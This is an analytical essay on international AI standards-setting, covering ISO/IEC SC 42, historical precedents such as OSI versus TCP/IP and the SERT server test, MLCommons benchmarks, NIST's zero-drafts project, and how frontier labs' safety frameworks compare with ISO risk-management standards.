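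The study focuses on harmful bias in language models. Researchers had worked on algorithmic bias for years, but language models made it harder to measure. If a program sorts job applicants, an evaluator can count how many people from each group get an interview. A language model produces text for many purposes, so there is no single outcome to count. Any bias in the model also carries over into the products that other companies build on it.

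Interviewees generally thought international standards could help, but they saw four problems. One was that few organisations use existing AI standards. Consortia and government institutes publish documents on the same subjects, often in closer cooperation with AI companies, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) likewise reports that companies are unsure which standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

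Standards committees are also poorly suited to questions of value, because they expect members to argue on technical grounds. One ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and so avoids saying what is fair. Countries with different discrimination laws can agree on such a text, but the organisation that uses it still has to answer the hardest question, which is what counts as fair.

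Opinions on participation were mixed. One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on, and Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating and 25 observing countries in SC 42. The study suggests supporting groups that struggle to take part through small, continuing grants, better training, and citation-like credit for academics.

The last problem was speed, because committees need consensus and experts do not yet agree on how to make a language model fair. ISO's faster procedures are still slow compared with AI development, and they give other members less time to notice if a company has written the rules to suit itself.

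### How far the findings apply to frontier safety

Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that fairness does not represent every area of AI. They usually report that "some" or "multiple" interviewees held a view, without giving numbers, so readers cannot tell how common it was. ISO funded the research through a grant, but they advise ISO to stay away from the frontier, which suggests the funding did not bias the result in ISO's favour.

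Because the study concerns fairness, it may overstate the conflict over values in frontier safety and understate the problem of speed. Countries disagree about what fairness means, but nearly all would agree that a model should not help someone make a nerve agent, even if they would accept different levels of risk. Researchers have also studied bias for much longer than they have studied how to measure a model's ability to help with such weapons.

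The finding that OpenAI and some other leading developers were largely absent from formal standards work already looks dated. By February 2026 OpenAI had an AI standards lead, who spoke on a panel in India (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, 2026). Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said on the same panel that the company had not invested heavily in standards before but now gave them the highest priority, because regulation referred to standards that did not exist yet. The head of the Frontier Model Forum also wanted the Forum's best practices to become formal standards. Regulation seems to have given these companies a reason to take part that the market had not provided.

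### Whether a newcomer could replace ISO

To address these problems, Roberts and Ziosi consider replacing ISO, speeding it up, or dividing the work between ISO and faster bodies. The internet is the best precedent for replacing ISO.

In 1977 ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for connecting computers, and it published the seven-layer model behind them in 1984. From August 1990, American federal agencies had to ask for OSI products when they bought networks, and several European governments had similar policies. The rival rules, TCP/IP, came from research funded by the US Defense Department, whose ARPANET network switched to them on 1 January 1983. A popular version of the Unix operating system included working TCP/IP code at low cost, which helped it spread. The IETF, which first met in January 1986, took over much of TCP/IP's development.

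Anyone could join the IETF as an individual and read its documents for free. It made decisions by "rough consensus" rather than formal votes, and expected working software before a protocol could advance. OSI's committees had to satisfy telephone companies, computer makers and governments, and often did so by adding options, so two products could both follow the standards and still fail to connect. By the time OSI products were widely available, users already had a network that worked. The American government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995. Some of OSI's work survives in the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

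OSI lost to TCP/IP even though governments told their agencies to buy OSI products, because users gained more by joining the larger network. Adopting a safety standard brings no such benefit, so a new standards body would depend more on regulators and certifiers to get its standard adopted, and ISO and its European counterparts already have close ties with them. Working software is also weaker evidence that a safety standard is sound. If two computers exchange data, the protocol works, but a model that passes a safety test may still be dangerous, and it could take a disaster to show that the test was poor.

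The precedent is more useful where a safety measure is part of an interface. TLS, the IETF protocol that encrypts web traffic, protects people from harm, but it spread partly because a browser and a website must both use it for it to work. Rules for how AI agents identify themselves or ask for permission might spread similarly, through a protocol that many products already share. A new body could plausibly displace ISO in setting those rules, but probably not in setting limits on dangerous abilities.

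### Cihon's case for the established bodies

Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that AI did not necessarily need new institutions. ISO and similar bodies already knew how to bring experts to agreement, and had helped spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. Governments, buyers and trade rules could then give the standards force. The groups behind shared AI software, such as TensorFlow, had no comparable experience checking whether people around the world followed their standards.

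Cihon also hoped that standards would build trust between competing laboratories and states. A laboratory that credibly committed to a standard would reveal something about its safety practices without publishing its research. Early agreements on definitions and measurements could lead to stricter ones later, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol.

In 2019 Cihon argued that market pressure would not make laboratories adopt standards for fundamental research, which is remote from anything they sell. The leading laboratories were also absent from the standards committees. He suggested that some standards might benefit from independent development before an international body took them over.

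A few years later, Cihon raised a more basic doubt, that standards have difficulty influencing the leading developers. Standards usually spread the leaders' good practices to everyone else, which raises the minimum. Using a standard to restrain the leaders would reverse the usual direction of influence. Cihon thought this difficult but possible, and said that a dedicated standards organisation for AI safety could make sense. He suggested that the Joint Development Foundation, which gives technical groups a ready-made legal structure, might host it.

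That foundation has already taken outside documents to ISO and IEC, including SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software. ISO and IEC published it as ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. The SPDX group kept working and released version 3.0 in April 2024, when the ISO/IEC edition was still version 2.2.1. Users had to choose between the current version and the one that countries had approved. This is mostly an inconvenience for a format, but a safety test could stop being useful within three years.

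ISO could try to close such gaps by using its faster procedures more often. Roberts and Ziosi reject this as the main solution because it would weaken the consensus that gives ISO its reputation and still leave it slower than a consortium or an institute. They think more fundamental reform would be very difficult and carry the same risk.

### Standards above, specifications below

Roberts and Ziosi prefer to give ISO the general rules and other bodies the technical detail. Manufacturers of shipping containers need little more than a standard that gives dimensions and strength, but a standard for advanced AI needs a second layer with more technical detail. ISO might require a developer to test a model before release and justify its choice of tests, while a consortium or safety institute might supply the tests and update them for each generation of models. Roberts and Ziosi call these layers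 standards and specifications, though ISO also publishes documents called specifications.

ISO would focus on well-established problems, as it has tended to do since the 1990s, and leave new ones to faster bodies. It would also need closer ties with those bodies, especially AI safety institutes, where the study found its relations were weak.

This plan has no obvious place for danger thresholds. They are too specific and change too quickly for a general ISO standard, but setting them involves too much political judgement to leave to a consortium as a technical detail. If ISO required only that thresholds be "appropriate", whoever wrote the specification, or the developer, would choose them.

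ISO would also have to decide whether its standards should cite a fixed edition of the faster body's documents. Under ISO and IEC's drafting rules, a dated reference means one specific edition, while an undated reference means the latest edition, including any later changes. If a standard used a dated reference to a benchmark, countries would know what they had approved, but the benchmark could soon be too easy. An undated reference would let the outside body change what the standard required without another vote. That seems reasonable for corrections to test questions, but not for the score at which a model counts as dangerous.

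### MLCommons and the ISO testing standards

MLCommons has so far linked its work to ISO more loosely. Its safety benchmark AILuminate, released in December 2024, tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and hate. The chatbot then gets one of five grades, based mostly on how its share of unsafe answers compares with that of reference models.

According to MLCommons, part 2 (testing techniques) and part 3 (verification and validation) of the ISO/IEC 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. Both parts reached the publication stage around the time of SC 42's plenary in Sydney, apparently in late 2025.

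The documents cite AILuminate only as an example, so MLCommons did not have to change its benchmarks and remains free to update them. The countries that approved the documents also did not endorse AILuminate's hazard categories or decide how many unsafe answers a model with a good grade may give. A customer could still mistake the citation for ISO's approval of a grade.

The consortium has more influence where it helps draft standards. It contributes to ISO/IEC 42119-8, SC 42's project on testing generative AI, and to ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to apply the management standard 42001. In 42003, it wants organisations to run benchmarks throughout an AI system's life, not only as a final check. Other countries' experts can reject or rewrite these proposals, so the result would have a better claim to international support than a citation.

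MLCommons also invites people to contribute through its own working groups, without going through the formal ISO process. This could bring in researchers who would never join a national committee. But their ideas reach ISO only if MLCommons passes them on, and MLCommons has an interest in standards that encourage the use of benchmarks.

### A server test that went from a consortium to ISO/IEC

A test of server energy efficiency is an example of a fuller handover. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that includes the main computer makers, developed the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT) for the US government's Energy Star label. SERT runs small programs on a server at several levels of load and compares the work done with the power used.

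| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | SPEC releases SERT, and Energy Star starts to require manufacturers to report results |
| 2017 | Version 2 combines the results into one score |
| 2019 | Energy Star introduces minimum scores |
| March 2020 | Minimum scores take effect in the EU |
| Later in 2020 | ISO and IEC publish a server efficiency standard that uses SERT, ISO/IEC 21836 |

The most important change came before the handover. The first version reported separate results for the processor, memory and storage, and the second combined them as follows:

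Overall efficiency = processor^0.65 × memory^0.30 × storage^0.05

Doubling a server's processor efficiency raises its overall score by 57%, while doubling its storage efficiency raises the score by only 3.5%. These weights reflect a judgement about what servers are for, and a company that sold storage-heavy machines might have preferred different ones. American and EU rules already used the weighted score by the time ISO and IEC published their standard. ISO and IEC members could still have asked for a different formula, but manufacturers might then have had to calculate two scores for the same server.

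This kind of handover is apparently common. A commenter on *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a short version of Cihon's argument, had worked on energy efficiency standards and recalled that Energy Star's standards had gone international "quite a bit".

SERT also had advantages that a frontier AI test would lack. Engineers can measure electricity precisely, and a server doesn't change its behaviour because it is being tested. SERT took about seven years to go from first release to ISO/IEC standard, which was tolerable for servers, but a test of dangerous AI abilities might be obsolete much sooner.

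### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to hand documents to standards bodies earlier. In March 2025 it announced its "zero drafts" project, in which it collects ideas from the public and turns them into a detailed draft for a standards body to develop. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* describes the project as a response to demands for both faster standards and a wider range of contributors, which are hard to meet together. NIST offered four topics and chose two, documentation and testing.

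For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, takes comments by email and in meetings that outside groups organise, and then writes a draft. NIST published the documentation draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, in July 2026, 16 months after the announcement. The testing document was still an outline when NIST updated its project page on 30 July. It will give organisations a general framework for testing rather than concentrate on particular methods, which leaves the tests themselves to others.

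The original topic of the documentation draft could have included whole AI systems, but NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed covering only datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on systems, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports. The 2026 draft still leaves systems to future work because NIST considers the practices for documenting them less mature.

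The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes the separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. This matters for frontier safety because those filters are among a developer's main safeguards. Amironesei and Dunietz say they found no principled way to include some components of this kind and leave out others, and they ask reviewers for suggestions. That is a fair reason, but a company could document its model fully under the draft without saying how well its filters work.

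NIST plans to submit the final text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it and SC 42 accepts, the usual drafting and voting will begin, and NIST will be "just one voice among many". The draft already uses ISO and IEC's conventions, such as "shall" for a requirement and "should" for advice, so SC 42 will have less to rewrite. But if SC 42 opened the project in spring 2027 and used its full 36 months, the final vote would come in spring 2030, five years after NIST announced the scheme.

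In SC 42, NIST would still have a proposer's usual advantage. A slide presentation by NIST (2026) lists among its aims making the United States a pre-eminent force in AI standards, so other countries will reasonably ask whether the draft reflects the wider AI community or mainly American priorities. Some civil society interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that being able to comment on drafts did not replace full participation. Still, SC 42 would receive the text before any law required it, so its members could change the scope without causing anyone much trouble.

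The draft also offers a practical way to divide the work, because its templates for describing datasets and models can be extended with "profiles". SC 42 could agree on the basic templates, and a safety institute could add a profile for frontier models with fields for dangerous abilities and the tests used. The institute could then revise its profile without reopening the rest of the standard.

### Company safety frameworks and ISO's risk standards

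Dividing the work would be easier if companies' safety frameworks and existing standards already fitted together. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with established risk management standards. The standards included ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

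The frameworks and the standards follow roughly the same steps. They assign responsibility, decide which risks matter, assess them and choose safeguards. But they are strong in different places:

| Step | Strength of company frameworks | What the standards add |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Incident reporting and outside testing in some frameworks | Clear accountability, enough resources and continual improvement |
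| Risk criteria | Thresholds for specific abilities | Reasons for each criterion, and a link to likelihood and severity |
| Finding risks | A list of frontier risks, such as cyberattacks | A thorough procedure that isn't limited to a list |
| Analysis | Quick tests that trigger deeper ones | Several methods, combined into an estimate of risk |
| Safeguards | Measures specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | A justified plan and a check on the risk that remains |

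The largest gap concerns thresholds. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, so an engineer can compare an estimate with that limit. Most AI company thresholds describe a dangerous ability in words, and the companies' frameworks rarely explain how a test result relates to the chance or scale of real harm. Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether a given level meant the same risk for weapons as for automated AI research. A future ISO standard could require companies to explain these links, but there is no accident record for frontier AI from which to calculate them.

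The documents also define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO 14971, the medical device standard, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI's framework refers to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If a competitor had already released a dangerous model, a second one might add little marginal risk even though the total danger was high. A developer would find it harder to ignore that danger under the ISO 14971 definition. To combine these approaches, an ISO committee would have to decide what a company is responsible for.

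The comparison covers what companies wrote in 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may do more internally. The study's contributors included James Gealy, who edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, and Rebecca Weiss, who runs MLCommons. They know the subject well, but they also work on the kind of standards the study recommends. The study's main conclusion still seems sound, because the two sets of documents rarely contradict each other outright and each covers things the other leaves out.

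### Whether ISO's approval comes too late

ISO's approval process gives countries that had no part in the first draft of an outside document a chance to object, amend it or vote it down, which its authors can't provide on their own. The prospect of that vote may also improve the text, since drafters who need broad support have a reason to consult sceptics early. The resulting standard also has a stronger claim to international status under trade law.

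How much legitimacy ISO approval adds to a standard written elsewhere depends on whether members can still realistically reject it. Suppose three AI companies agree on a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities in 2027. Over the next two years, they build their tests around it, auditors train staff to apply it and regulators start to cite it. If the companies then offer it to ISO, a country that wants a stricter limit will have to ask everyone to redo that work. A vote in favour might mean only that members preferred an imperfect rule to a disruptive change.

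If the companies went to ISO in 2027 instead, members would have more freedom but less evidence, and could easily settle on a threshold that later proved far too high or too low. A reasonable compromise would be to use the threshold provisionally while SC 42 worked on it, with a fixed expiry date and published reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Developers would then have less reason to treat the limit as permanent.

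ISO could also approve the test and leave the limit to governments, as happened with servers. ISO/IEC 21836 specifies how to measure a server's energy efficiency but sets no pass mark. The EU requires a score of at least 9.0 for servers with one processor socket. Each country could choose its own limit without disputing the test. This would work less well for frontier AI, because an inefficient server mostly wastes its owner's electricity, while harm from a dangerous model can cross borders.
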